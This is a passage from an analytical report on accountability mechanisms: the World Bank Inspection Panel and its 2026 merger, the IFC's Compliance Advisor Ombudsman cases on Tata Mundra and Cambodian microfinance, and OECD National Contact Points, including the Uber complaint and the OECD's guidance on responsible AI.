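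Other gaps could make the results look worse than they are. The researchers excluded informal solutions, and the Panel closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. They also left the European Investment Bank out of much of the analysis because it published too little information. Counting promises also cannot show how much of the harm was repaired.

Accountability Counsel does research, but it also represents complainants and lobbies for stronger mechanisms. It claims partial credit for the Panel's 2020 reforms, including mediation and the longer filing period. Because it campaigns to change the mechanisms, it has an interest in finding that they fall short, but it also has an interest in finding that complaints are worth filing. Readers can accept its main conclusion without trusting its judgment, because it took the figures from the banks' own documents and published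 the data.

### Deterrence inside the Bank

Some defenders of the Panel say counts like these miss its main effect, which is that even staff who never face a complaint prepare projects more carefully because they might. People who follow the Bank call this "panel-proofing". The Panel receives about six complaints a year, while the Bank approves hundreds of projects, so if the Panel matters much to the average villager, it must be largely through deterrence. Accountability Counsel itself notes that the founders of these mechanisms cared more about institutional learning than about remedy.

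The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a harm that staff avoided leaves no complaint to count. The changes after the Uganda case are the best evidence for it here, since they altered contracts on projects that nobody had complained about. The Bank Information Center offers as a counterexample the child sexual abuse that later came to light at Bridge International Academies, a chain of schools in which the IFC had invested. The IFC invested before the Panel reported on Uganda, so the case does not show that the new rules failed. It does suggest that the IFC was slow to check its existing investments in light of lessons from elsewhere in the World Bank Group.

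Deterrence also depends on how a complaint affects the people who made the mistake. A Panel report can embarrass managers before the board, delay a project and take up months of staff time, but the procedures set no penalty for a finding. Staff may also protect themselves by keeping better records or avoiding risky projects in places that need them. Deterrence does not help the family at Olkaria without a house, and if it is the Panel's main achievement, the Panel does more for people living near future projects than for those who file complaints.

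### The merger

On June 8, 2026, the boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the IFC's watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The World Bank (2026) said that the new office would report directly to the boards, independently of management, and would investigate, mediate and give advice. The decision followed work by a task force that began gathering evidence in September 2025.

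The task force judged the existing offices by criteria adapted from the UN Guiding Principles. It dropped "rights-compatible" and "based on engagement and dialogue" and added how far a mechanism helps repair harm, a criterion that critics of Principle 31 had long wanted.

One argument for merging is that it would make complaining easier. People harmed by a project may not know which arm of the Group financed it, yet the arm currently determines which office they approach and which rules apply. The Bank Information Center, which supports the merger, adds that a single office could apply lessons from public projects to private ones. It points to the Inter-American Development Bank, which already has one mechanism for both kinds of project and, in the Center's view, fewer procedural hurdles. But the Center wants the new office to have broader eligibility rules, strong monitoring, and the power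 to start its own investigations and recommend remedies. It accepts that a badly designed merger would entrench the current weaknesses.

Opponents of the merger doubt that the number of offices is the problem. Accountability Counsel's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* quotes its own Stephanie Amoako as saying that the task force itself had found the existing mechanisms "generally working well". *Recommendations on the draft report on the potential integration* (2026), by the Indian campaign group Centre for Financial Accountability, objected that the draft concentrated on reorganising offices and left structural gaps in place. The study's findings support this objection. Complaints fail at the entry test and promises fail during implementation, and a merger won't fix either problem unless the rules also change.

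Opponents also distrust the process. Schäfer complains that the task force's final report became public only after the vote, and that staff of the existing mechanisms had too little influence on it. The IFC's board gave opponents another reason for distrust that month when it rejected the CAO's findings on Cambodian microfinance. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion piece that Amoako co-wrote, calls the boards' overruling of the CAO unprecedented.

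The Bank has responded by promising "non-regression", meaning that the new policy will not weaken existing protections. Devex's *World Bank pledges ‘no regression’ as it weighs accountability overhaul* reports that Parameswaran Iyer, who represents India on the board, told campaigners in October 2025 that "no dilution, no regression" was at the heart of the review. But the offices have different rules. The CAO has opened an investigation on its own initiative and routinely monitors what happens after its findings, while the Panel needs the board's approval to verify an action plan. If the new office kept the Panel's rules for public projects and the CAO's for private ones, nobody would lose protection, but complainants would still face two systems. The promise does not require the Bank to apply the stronger rule everywhere, which would give many complainants more protection than they have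 now.

Campaigners treated the choice of a leader as the first test. The CAO's policy requires civil society representatives on the committee that selects its head, and more than 50 groups asked the boards to do the same. On November 4, 2026, the Group named Um Woo-chong, who spent three decades in development finance and was managing director general of the Asian Development Bank from 2021 to 2024 (Choi, 2026, *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*). Um knows how development banks work, but was part of the management of one.

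Um takes office on January 18, 2027. The policy that will set the new office's powers had not yet been written when Schäfer's article appeared in July 2026. In the meantime, the three existing offices continue to take complaints under their own rules.

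## The IFC watchdog: an Indian power plant and Cambodian microfinance

The IFC finances private companies, so people harmed by its projects are usually in dispute with a business as well as a bank. They can complain to its watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which the World Bank Group set up in 1999. The CAO also covers the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the Group's insurer of private investments. The CAO first reported to the Group's president, but since 2021 it has reported to the boards of the two institutions.

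If the complainants and the company are willing, the CAO arranges mediation. If not, it considers whether to investigate. It has more freedom here than the Inspection Panel because it makes the decision itself, and the board becomes involved only if IFC management asks for a review. Investigators then check whether IFC staff followed the IFC's environmental and social policies. They make no findings against the company, and they are not allowed to judge whether the policies are good enough.

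The CAO cannot order the IFC to pay compensation, leave an investment or penalise a client. But if the CAO finds that the IFC broke its own policies and that this contributed to harm, management is supposed to give the board an action plan with deadlines. The CAO checks whether management carries it out. A complainant who wants the IFC to repair the harm therefore needs a finding of non-compliance.

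### Tata Mundra

The Tata Mundra power plant, on the coast of Gujarat in western India, burns imported coal and can generate about 4,000 megawatts. In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend US$450 million to its owner, Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of Tata Power. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social plan and allowed the IFC to withdraw its support if the company did not.

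Fishing families live on the shore near the plant for most of the year and go back to their villages for the monsoon. In 2011 their association, Machimar Adhikar Sangharsh Sangathan, complained to the CAO. It said that hot water from the plant's cooling system was reducing the catch, that the plant had cut off access to fishing grounds, and that coal dust and ash were polluting the air.

The CAO reported in 2013 that the IFC had not made sure the company considered these seasonal residents when it assessed the plant's risks. Nobody had consulted them properly at the start, so the company missed chances to avoid or reduce the harm. The CAO also faulted the IFC's handling of air pollution and the discharge of warm water.

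IFC management disputed much of this, and Jim Yong Kim, then the Group's president, accepted its response. Management later published a plan that relied heavily on further studies. When the CAO checked on progress in 2015, it called for a faster approach aimed expressly at remedy. The CAO had largely agreed with the families, but the plant kept running and they had received no compensation.

### Jam v. IFC

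In April 2015 Budha Ismail Jam, other fishermen and farmers, and a village near the plant sued the IFC in a federal court in Washington. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, they asked for damages and a court order against the IFC, and used the CAO's report as evidence. The IFC argued that it was immune from suit, and two courts agreed.

The dispute was about how to interpret a 1945 law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. At the time, foreign governments had almost complete immunity in American courts. The United States later narrowed it, and a 1976 law lets people sue a foreign government over its commercial activities, though not over acts that only a state can perform. The IFC argued that Congress had fixed organisations' immunity at its 1945 level, while the fishermen argued that it should change whenever governments'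 immunity changes.

In February 2019 the Supreme Court sided with the fishermen by seven votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that when a law grants one group the "same" immunity as another, it means the immunity the other group has now. Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought Congress had wanted to protect organisations from such lawsuits, since much of their work could count as commercial. Roberts answered that the risk was limited because an organisation's founding treaty can give it broader immunity, a development bank's loans may not all be commercial, and a claim must rest on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States.

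This last condition defeated the claim when the case went back to the lower courts. The fishermen argued that the IFC had done wrong in Washington, where its staff approved the loan and kept paying it out. But under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, judges must look at the conduct that injured the person suing. In that case, a Californian had bought a rail pass in the United States and lost her legs in an accident at an Austrian station. The Court held that her claim was based on what happened in Austria. By the same reasoning, a trial judge in 2020 and an appeals court in 2021 held that the fishermen's claim was based on the building and running of a plant in India. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

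No American court decided whether the IFC had treated the fishermen wrongly. The 2019 ruling rejected the view that the IFC has almost complete immunity in American courts, but it does little for most of the people harmed by IFC projects. Nearly all of them live abroad, where the dam, mine or power plant is. For them, the CAO is often the only body that will examine what the IFC did.

### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

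In February 2022, while the fishermen's last appeal was pending, the Cambodian human rights organisation LICADHO and the land rights group Equitable Cambodia filed a complaint with the CAO on behalf of 18 people who had taken out small loans. The borrowers asked the CAO to keep their names secret because they feared reprisals. Each had borrowed from at least one of six lenders, including Amret, which lent to Vannak and Sreyleak in Ratanakiri. The IFC had put money into three of the lenders directly and was exposed to the other three through investment funds.

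Some of the parties were interested in mediation, but they could not all agree to it, and in June 2023 the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) decided to investigate. *Cambodia*, the CAO's public record of the case, shows that IFC management asked the board sixteen days later to review the decision, arguing that the IFC's environmental and social policies did not cover harm to borrowers. The board had ten working days to respond and extended the deadline to July 28. On that day management withdrew its request, so the board never ruled on whether the policies covered such harm, the question that later decided the case. The request delayed the investigation by only a few weeks.

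A team from the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) spent three weeks in Cambodia in 2024. It met all 18 households, interviewed staff at eight of the lenders' branches, and telephoned 30 other borrowers it had picked at random from the lenders' lists. The CAO reported its findings in *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC's Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), which it sent to the board that October.

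Fifteen of the 18 said their livelihoods had suffered after they sold farmland or other assets to repay loans. Ten had taken children out of school, and in every case the children went to work. Six households had cut back on food. Seven complainants were Indigenous and had sold plots that overlapped with their community's land. All but one said that lenders' staff had threatened them, for example with the police, the courts or the loss of their home.

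The CAO traced these harms partly to what the IFC had failed to check. The average microfinance loan in Cambodia grew from US$409 in 2006 to US$4,578 in 2023, or from about two thirds of the country's annual output per person to almost double it. The IFC had warned of over-indebtedness in a 2015 paper, yet it rated all 13 investments in the case as medium or low risk without considering the well-documented harm to borrowers. It confirmed that the lenders had complaint procedures but did not examine whether these worked. Some borrowers told the CAO that lenders had used the procedures to intimidate them.

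Most of this evidence is testimony. The IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) points out that most complainants had no formal records of their land sales and that all 18 had also borrowed from lenders with no link to the IFC. No IFC-backed lender had seized their land or taken part in a sale. These are fair reasons for caution about how much harm to attribute to the IFC. But management called the harm serious, and the complainants' accounts resemble what earlier studies had found among other Cambodian borrowers. The CAO did not try to measure how common such treatment is among the country's roughly 1.5 million microfinance borrowers.

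### Whether the policy covers borrowers

Management's main defence was that the IFC could not have broken its 2012 Sustainability Policy because the policy did not apply. The policy defines social impacts as effects on the "surrounding community and workers" of the business activity that the IFC supports. Management argued that when a farmer borrows to plant cassava, the business activity is the cassava farming. On that reading, the policy would protect neighbours if the farming polluted their water, but it would not cover the farmer, because the farmer is the lender's customer and the policy does not list customers among the people it protects.

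The IFC has a separate system for protecting borrowers, based on consumer protection principles that the microfinance industry uses. Its staff review a lender's rules on debt collection before investing, and some contracts require the lender to follow the principles. Management said that most large development banks, including the World Bank, also keep the two subjects apart, though it acknowledged that the European Investment Bank has combined them since 2022.

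The CAO read the same policy as covering borrowers. Nothing in it excludes them, and under the IFC's guidance the framework covers even unusual impacts unless a provision specifically rules them out. The policy also commits the IFC to ensuring that the costs of development do not fall disproportionately on poor or vulnerable people, who include many microfinance borrowers. And the IFC requires lenders to have a system for managing the social risks of their loans.

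The CAO also relied on a list of what IFC clients may not finance. For microfinance, the list rules out activities that impinge on Indigenous people's land without their documented consent. This looks like the CAO's best evidence, because it mentions microfinance by name. But management reasonably replied that the list restricts what a loan may pay for, such as clearing a neighbour's forest, and doesn't cover pledging one's own plot as security. Management also warned that the CAO's reading could lead lenders to refuse Indigenous customers altogether.

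Both readings are defensible, since the policy's definition of impacts favors management's and its stated purpose favors the CAO's. The choice matters to borrowers because the CAO can enforce only environmental and social policies. A borrower can complain to the CAO if the IFC ignores a rule against abusive debt collection that is part of the Sustainability Policy. If the rule is part of the consumer protection system instead, the borrower has to rely on the IFC to check that lenders follow it. The CAO found that the IFC did not monitor lenders' compliance with that system after investing. Management says it makes annual visits, but it accepted that monitoring needed to improve.

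### The board's decision and the "special" plan

Management told the board in February 2026 that it had broken no policy and so would present no action plan. On June 23 the board approved management's report. The next day the board stated that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC 2026), without explaining why it preferred management's reading. It also approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants.

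Most of the plan already existed. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's *IFC Board Decision on CAO Cases Relating to Financial Consumer Protection* (2026) reproduces the board's instructions for management to update its existing report so that it referred to the plan by that name. The board did add one useful safeguard by having the CAO monitor what the 18 receive. In February, management had proposed leaving this to the Group's own evaluation office. The table compares the CAO's main recommendations with what the IFC agreed to do.

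| | CAO recommended | IFC agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets individual help | Borrowers in difficulty at all the lenders, including the 18 | The 18, with a later offer to 11 others |
| Debts | Pauses, restructuring, or forgiveness of interest or debt | Restructuring, deferred payments or changes to interest |
| Lost livelihoods | Help with work or income | No specific support |
| Future complaints | A body independent of lenders, whose decisions lenders promise to follow | Lenders' own complaint desks and national bodies, with support for a future ombudsman |
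| Future investments | Binding contract terms and checks under the Sustainability Policy | New checks and contract terms under the separate consumer protection system |

Under the plan, the IFC will pay for a facilitator to take each complainant's case to the lender's complaint desk and, if that fails, to national bodies. Two of these, a consumer centre and a mediation service, did not exist when the borrowers first complained. When IFC staff met them in November 2025, all 18 agreed to try this route. Only one had used a lender's complaint desk before, so help reaching the right office has some value.

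The plan helps much less if someone has already sold the farm. In November 2025 only 11 of the 18 still owed money to an IFC-backed lender. The other seven have no such loan to restructure, and the plan offers them no money to replace what they sold. Some complainants had told the IFC they wanted to buy back their land. Management said that debt forgiveness and livelihood support went beyond national rules and good industry practice, but the industry standards it cites allow lenders to write off loans in exceptional cases of distress.

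The Bank Information Center, a campaign group, called the decision a "coup" against the CAO in its *Statement on the World Bank Group Board’s Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026). Janine Ferretti, the CAO's director general, resigned the day after the board's statement. In *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026), she wrote that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board’s decision" but did not criticise it directly. The board thanked her and, according to IFC (2026), was already recruiting a head for the office that will replace the CAO after the Group merges its complaint mechanisms.

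### The July order

On July 6 the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) announced that the board had also told it to suspend every open case about consumer protection in microfinance, and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. The CAO lists nine such cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. Its staff were to ask 11 of the Cambodian complainants whether they would accept the same help as the original 18 instead of an investigation.

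A couple in the position of Vannak and Sreyleak can no longer take a complaint about their loan to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). The order also affected people who were not asking for a finding against the IFC. In one of the listed cases, the CAO had mediated settlements between borrowers and two lenders, LOLC in December 2025 and Amret in March 2026. In another, the lender ACLEDA had settled directly with a borrower while the CAO was still assessing the complaint. The mediated terms are confidential, so how much the borrowers got is not public. But the lenders had been willing to negotiate, and at least some complaints had moved faster than the investigation, which took more than two years.

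Management saw these mediations differently, reporting that lenders felt they undermined the complaint desks and national bodies the IFC was trying to build up, and diverted staff time from them. A country does need complaint procedures that work without help from Washington, but nothing prevented the borrowers from using those as well as mediation, and the new bodies have a short record. Cambodia's consumer centre received 276 complaints about all kinds of banking in the first nine months of 2025 and had resolved 81 percent of them, though this figure does not measure what the customers obtained.

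*International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, by the investigative journalism consortium ICIJ, quotes Arna Hartmann of Johns Hopkins University, who has worked with large development banks on accountability. Hartmann called the order "unheard of" and said the CAO would now have to send complainants back to IFC management.

Campaigners have tried to get the decision reversed. In a joint statement of July 13, published by the Dutch group Both ENDS, they accused the board of contradicting the CAO's investigation "without any evidence". Other groups turned to the network of development bank complaint offices, which requires its members to be operationally independent. In Inclusive Development International's *Joint letter to IAMnet re World Bank Board’s invalidation of CAO investigation*, they asked the network to suspend the CAO until somebody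 could guarantee its independence. Suspension would penalize the CAO, which lost the dispute, but it would also embarrass the board, which has few other reasons to reconsider. On August 9, Indigenous communities and their supporters repeated the demand for a reversal in *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026), a statement published by CENTRAL, a Cambodian labour rights group.

### Overreach, or a judge in its own cause

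The board has a serious case. It adopts the IFC's policies, and the CAO's job is only to check whether staff followed them. An ombudsman that reads new duties into a policy is in effect writing policy, and here the new duties would have applied to investments made as long ago as 2004. The consequences would also have reached far beyond Cambodia. Over the past 20 years the IFC has lent US$6.2 billion to around 330 microfinance and small-business lenders, and the complainants' representatives told IFC staff that they wanted complaint offices to hear microfinance borrowers everywhere. A board might reasonably want to decide for itself whether to add such duties.

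The board has acted on the CAO's findings in another case from Cambodia. DevelopmentAid's *IFC reforms due diligence rules after Cambodia hydropower accountability probe* describes the complaint, which concerned a hydropower project and the IFC's investment in ABBank, a Vietnamese bank. The CAO found that the IFC had not properly examined the bank's risks, and the board approved an ordinary action plan. People who live near a dam are plainly part of a "surrounding community", so the case did not raise the question that divided the CAO and management over microfinance.

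But the size of the microfinance business also gave the board a reason to prefer the narrower reading. The board oversees the IFC, and upholding the CAO's finding would have exposed many other investments to complaints. The board's reading may still be right, but given its interest in the outcome, it should have published its reasoning and not only its conclusion.

The timing is harder to defend. Management raised its objection to the CAO's jurisdiction in June 2023, before the investigation began, and the board could have settled it then. Instead, management withdrew the request, the CAO investigated for two years, and 18 frightened people told investigators about their debts. The board accepted the objection only after reading the findings. It left open whether a future version of the policy should cover borrowers, but stopped the CAO from hearing any of them in the meantime.

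So the IFC's governing body was able to change the jurisdiction of the office investigating the IFC while the case was under way, and to apply the change to other people's pending complaints. Legislatures also change laws, but they normally leave pending cases to the courts. Here, the same body wrote the policy, interpreted it and supervised the institution accused of breaking it.

In the Cambodian case, the board went further than management had at Tata Mundra by replacing the CAO's main finding with its own. There, management disputed the CAO's findings and the fishermen got little from them, but the findings stood, and the fishermen could use them as evidence in court. If the CAO was wrong about the policy in the Cambodian case, the board could have corrected the error for future complaints and still required an ordinary action plan for the people whose case it had allowed to proceed.

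The rules for the merged complaint office could prevent this from happening again by requiring the board to settle any objection to jurisdiction before an investigation begins and forbidding it to reopen the question afterwards. The board could still narrow the policy, but only before it knew what the investigators had found.

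## OECD National Contact Points

The World Bank's complaint offices only take complaints about projects financed by the Bank or the IFC, and most multinational companies operate without money from either. People harmed by such a company can often complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), a government office that hears complaints under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Another 14 governments have signed up to the Guidelines, so 52 countries now have an NCP.

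The Guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies. Governments adopted them in 1976, and added the complaint procedure in 2000 and a chapter on human rights in 2011. Other chapters cover employment, the environment, bribery, tax and consumers. Companies are supposed to carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm their business might cause, preventing or reducing it, and helping to repair it. They have no legal duty to do this, but governments that adhere to the Guidelines must set up an NCP.

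The Guidelines set a much broader standard than the IFC's policy, which management interprets as excluding a lender's customers. The Guidelines have a chapter on consumers.

### Complaining in the company's home country

An NCP can take a complaint about any company operating "in or from" its country. The word "from" lets people in a country without an NCP complain to the NCP in the country where the company is based.

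Myanmar, for example, has no NCP. In 2021, the year of the military coup there, the Norwegian phone company Telenor decided to sell its Myanmar subsidiary to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a Dutch research group, complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. In mediation, the two sides agreed to commission an independent study and to explore a fund or similar scheme for people whose digital records put them at risk. They then disagreed, mainly over the scheme.

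In December 2025 the NCP concluded that Telenor had not done enough human rights due diligence and should actively help repair the harm. SOMO's *Telenor failed to respect human rights in Myanmar sale* quotes the NCP's finding that giving user data to a junta that spies on opponents "may be regarded as contribution" to abuses. Telenor (2025) disputed several conclusions and stressed that the NCP had held the junta mainly responsible. People in Myanmar got a hearing in Oslo that they could not have had at home, but the process took more than four years and produced only a recommendation that Telenor keep working on the relief scheme.

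A company from a country outside the system can also face a complaint if it operates in a country that has an NCP. In 2023 two French members of parliament complained to the French NCP about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer that sells in France. Mediation failed, and in September 2025 the NCP found that Shein had breached several provisions of the OECD Guidelines. Shein rejected the analysis.

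According to the OECD's annual report on the system, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), the complaints NCPs received in 2025 concerned events in 56 countries, 24 of which do not adhere to the Guidelines. Lebanon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Belarus came up most often among those 24. However, if neither the company's home country nor the country where the harm happened adheres, there is normally no NCP to approach.

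### The five steps

When a complaint involves several adhering countries, their NCPs first agree on which one will lead. The home country's NCP led in two thirds of the relevant cases closed in 2025. The OECD attributes this partly to a preference for changing policy at headquarters over intervening at a single site.

The NCP then makes an initial assessment to decide whether the issues deserve further examination. The UK NCP's *Initial assessment* of a trade union complaint about a British bank gives some of the tests, such as whether the complainants have an interest in the matter and whether examining it would serve the purpose of the Guidelines. Accepting a complaint does not mean the NCP thinks the company did anything wrong.

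If the NCP accepts the complaint, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation. Both sides must agree to take part and settle the terms of the talks. The NCP then publishes a final statement, which reports any agreement and may contain recommendations. Finally, the NCP follows up, often after a year, to check whether the company has done what it agreed to do or what the NCP recommended.

An NCP cannot force a company to attend, hand over documents or pay anyone. If a company refuses to take part, the NCP can still examine the complaint and publish recommendations. Some NCPs also issue a determination, which is a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines, but only seven of the 52 have done so in cases closed over the past three years. At the others, a company that refuses to take part risks little more than published recommendations.

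### Results in 2025

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record of 58 in 2020. Individuals filed 71% of them, up from 23% the year before, while the number from NGOs and trade unions changed little. The OECD thinks publicity may explain part of the rise. NCPs also asked for training on AI-generated complaints, so chatbots may have contributed too.

The outcomes come from a different set of complaints, the 56 that NCPs closed that year, many of them filed long before.

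| Complaints closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 56 |
| Accepted after initial assessment | 30 |
| Went to mediation | About 12 |
| Ended in an agreement | 7 |
| Accepted but ended without an agreement | 23 |
| Ended with a finding that the company had breached the Guidelines | 7 |

One closed complaint in eight therefore led to an agreement. NCPs had accepted 86% of the complaints from NGOs and 63% of those from trade unions, but only 39% of those from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals have trouble building a viable case and may misunderstand what an NCP does. NGOs probably also choose stronger cases, so the gap does not show how much an individual would gain from an NGO's help.

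More companies are agreeing to mediation. Companies' refusal to mediate accounted for 64% of cases without an agreement in 2023, but 39% in 2025. However, the OECD reports that 25% of mediated cases led to an agreement in 2025, down from 73% in 2023. The 2025 rate would mean about three agreements rather than seven, and the OECD does not explain the difference. The other four may have come from talks outside formal mediation.

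The average case took 29 months, about six months less than in 2024 but still roughly twice the recommended 12 to 14 months. The average NCP has fewer than two full-time staff, and the smallest has one person working about half a day a week.

Follow-up is weaker still. NCPs planned it for 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, yet they reported on only six cases in 2025. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the NCP recorded both sides' views without drawing a conclusion.

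OECD Watch, a network that represents civil society groups in the OECD's work on the Guidelines, keeps its own records. Its counts are smaller because they cover only complaints led by communities and NGOs, which made up 14 of the 56 that NCPs closed in 2025. The counts also include agreements that the parties reached outside the procedure. For 2024, its *State of Remedy 2024* lists three agreements that NCPs facilitated and one that the parties made on their own. *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) says that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed how companies behave, but that performance differs between countries and voluntary standards are not enough.

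OECD Watch's earlier reviews were harsher. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* describes an OECD Watch study of 250 complaints over 15 years, which found that the procedure almost never held companies accountable. Of 12 complaints from communities and NGOs that ended in 2018, two led to some form of remedy, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Report finds only two OECD Natl Contact Point cases brought by NGOs*. OECD Watch campaigns for binding laws, which gives it a reason to stress the failures of a voluntary system, but the OECD's own figures do not look very different. Those figures count agreements and recommendations, so they do not show how many complainants received anything.

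### Compensation and penalties

Some complaints have led to payments. In 2014 two groups, Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia, complained to the Australian NCP about the Australian bank ANZ, which had lent to a Cambodian sugar company whose plantation had displaced local families. In 2018 the NCP criticised the bank's decision to lend, and in 2020 ANZ agreed, without a court order, to give the families the gross profit it had made on the loan.

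The same two groups and LICADHO, which later took up the Cambodian borrowers' case at the CAO, complained to the British NCP that Bonsucro, the sugar certification scheme, had readmitted a Thai company, Mitr Phol, despite allegations that it had abused human rights in Cambodia. In 2022 the NCP found that Bonsucro had failed to do proper due diligence or use its influence over Mitr Phol. It found no breach in Bonsucro's complaint mechanism, though the mechanism had handled almost no complaints. The parties started talking again in January 2025, a few months after the NCP contacted them for its follow-up, and later reached an agreement on the underlying issues. The OECD does not give the agreement's terms. The case suggests that a finding can have some effect years later, even if the company ignores it at first.

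Companies that refuse to cooperate usually face only criticism. For example, complainants in Norway and the Netherlands objected to investments in a mine and steel project that the Korean company POSCO planned in India. The Dutch pension investor APG reached an agreement, but NBIM, the public body that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, refused to cooperate with the Norwegian NCP. The NCP responded with a final statement that OECD Watch (2013) called "blistering".

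In Canada, refusing to take part can have consequences. In 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee, a campaign group, complained about China Gold International Resources, a Vancouver company that runs a mine in Tibet. The company did not respond to the Canadian NCP's offer of help. In 2015 the NCP announced that the government would take this into account if the company applied for trade advocacy abroad or export finance. This is a sanction in Grant and Keohane's sense, but it works only on companies that want the government's support. China Gold may not have needed that support, because its largest shareholder is a Chinese state company.

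Few governments are set up to do the same. In 2025, only 17% of NCPs told the officials who decide on export credits and similar support that a company was involved in a complaint. OECD Watch's *50 years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) calls for every NCP to be able to issue determinations and recommend consequences for companies that refuse to engage. OECD Watch also wants better protection for complainants. In September 2026, it warned of reports that Indigenous representatives who had complained about the Norwegian energy company Statkraft were facing growing public exposure.

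### Uber's drivers

In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a trade union body, complained to the Dutch NCP about Uber's treatment of drivers around the world. The alliance objected to low pay, long hours, health risks and the way Uber blocked drivers' accounts. Drivers can't get work through the app once their accounts are blocked, and an algorithm may make that decision.

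The complaint named seven countries, including India, Nigeria, Panama and South Africa, which have no NCP. Uber is an American company, but the NCPs of Costa Rica, Britain and the United States agreed that the Dutch NCP should lead. According to the OECD, this was because a Dutch subsidiary, Uber B.V., signs the contracts with drivers in several of the countries, and Uber had chosen the Netherlands as the place to arbitrate disputes over those contracts. Uber's cross-border structure therefore gave drivers in countries without an NCP, such as Nigeria and South Africa, a forum in the Netherlands.

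The Dutch NCP accepted the complaint in 2022, and both sides accepted its offer to help. They never got as far as mediation because they could not agree on the terms. The NCP therefore examined the issues itself and published its findings in May 2025, four years after the complaint. It found that Uber had fallen short in three ways:

- Uber had not done proper due diligence on earnings, and there was a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage.
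- Its deactivation practices did not meet the Guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and complaint procedures. The NCP pointed to the risks of algorithmic decisions and to allegations of racial bias.
- Drivers and their representatives had too little say in decisions that affected them.

The NCP recommended changes on all three points and planned to check on them a year later. It could not order Uber to restore an account or pay a driver. In *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), the drivers' alliance IAATW urged the International Labour Conference, which sets global labour standards, to draw on the recommendations when writing new rules.

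A regulator with binding powers later dealt with part of the same problem. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million because its automated systems had cut drivers off from their accounts and the company had not properly informed them (DutchNews, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026). European law generally requires human involvement in decisions that significantly affect someone's life. Uber plans to appeal. It told reporters, in an article carried by Euronext, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

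The fine came from a separate proceeding, and there is no sign that the NCP's findings prompted it. Even Uber has to take an €825 million penalty seriously, and the NCP had no power to impose any penalty. But the regulator enforces privacy law, so it could not deal with drivers' pay, and the money from a fine goes to the state. The NCP could consider pay, discrimination and working conditions across several continents.

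### The guidance on responsible AI

In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how companies should apply the Guidelines when they develop or use artificial intelligence. It follows the OECD's six general steps for due diligence: a company should build responsible conduct into its policies, identify actual and possible harm, stop or reduce it, track the results, report on what it has done, and provide remedy or cooperate in providing it where appropriate. For each step, the guidance gives practical examples and refers to related rules such as the EU's AI Act.

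Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the guidance covers three groups of companies: suppliers of what AI systems need; companies that design, develop or operate the systems; and companies that use them. The first group includes investors and suppliers of hardware and data. A person wrongly refused a loan by an automated system could therefore complain about the bank, the developer, or both, and ask what each had done at each step. People living beside a data centre could ask the same of its owners and financiers.

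The guidance is voluntary and creates no new right to complain, because NCPs could already hear complaints about AI, as the Uber case shows. Complainants can use it to test a developer's claim that it acted responsibly, by asking whether the developer looked for the harm in question, consulted the people affected and offered a remedy. Consultation and remedy matter here because, according to the OECD, other frameworks for managing AI risk cover them less fully.

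Trade unions had wanted much more from the guidance. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) supported the project from the start, but objects in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the text does not discuss the particular risks of AI, such as companies using it to undermine unions or labour abuses in the AI supply chain, or how to address them. TUAC also complains that the guidance limits engagement with affected people to informing and consulting them, and does not acknowledge collective bargaining.

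The criticism matters for complaints because if the guidance listed surveillance of union members as a known risk, a company could hardly say it had not thought to check for it. Under general wording, complainants have to show that the company should have foreseen the risk. The OECD could reply that a list would soon be out of date and that companies might ignore risks not on it. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch shares the unions' disappointment and adds that the guidance does not address governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. It still advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints. The OECD plans online models that apply the guidance to specific risks, which could fill some of the gaps.

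A complaint about one of the big American developers would probably go to the US NCP, which received more complaints than any other NCP from 2023 to 2025 and has two to three full-time staff. China does not adhere to the Guidelines, but people could complain about a Chinese developer in an adhering country where it operates, as the French politicians did with Shein. People cannot use the procedure to complain about a government's own use of AI, because the Guidelines apply to companies.

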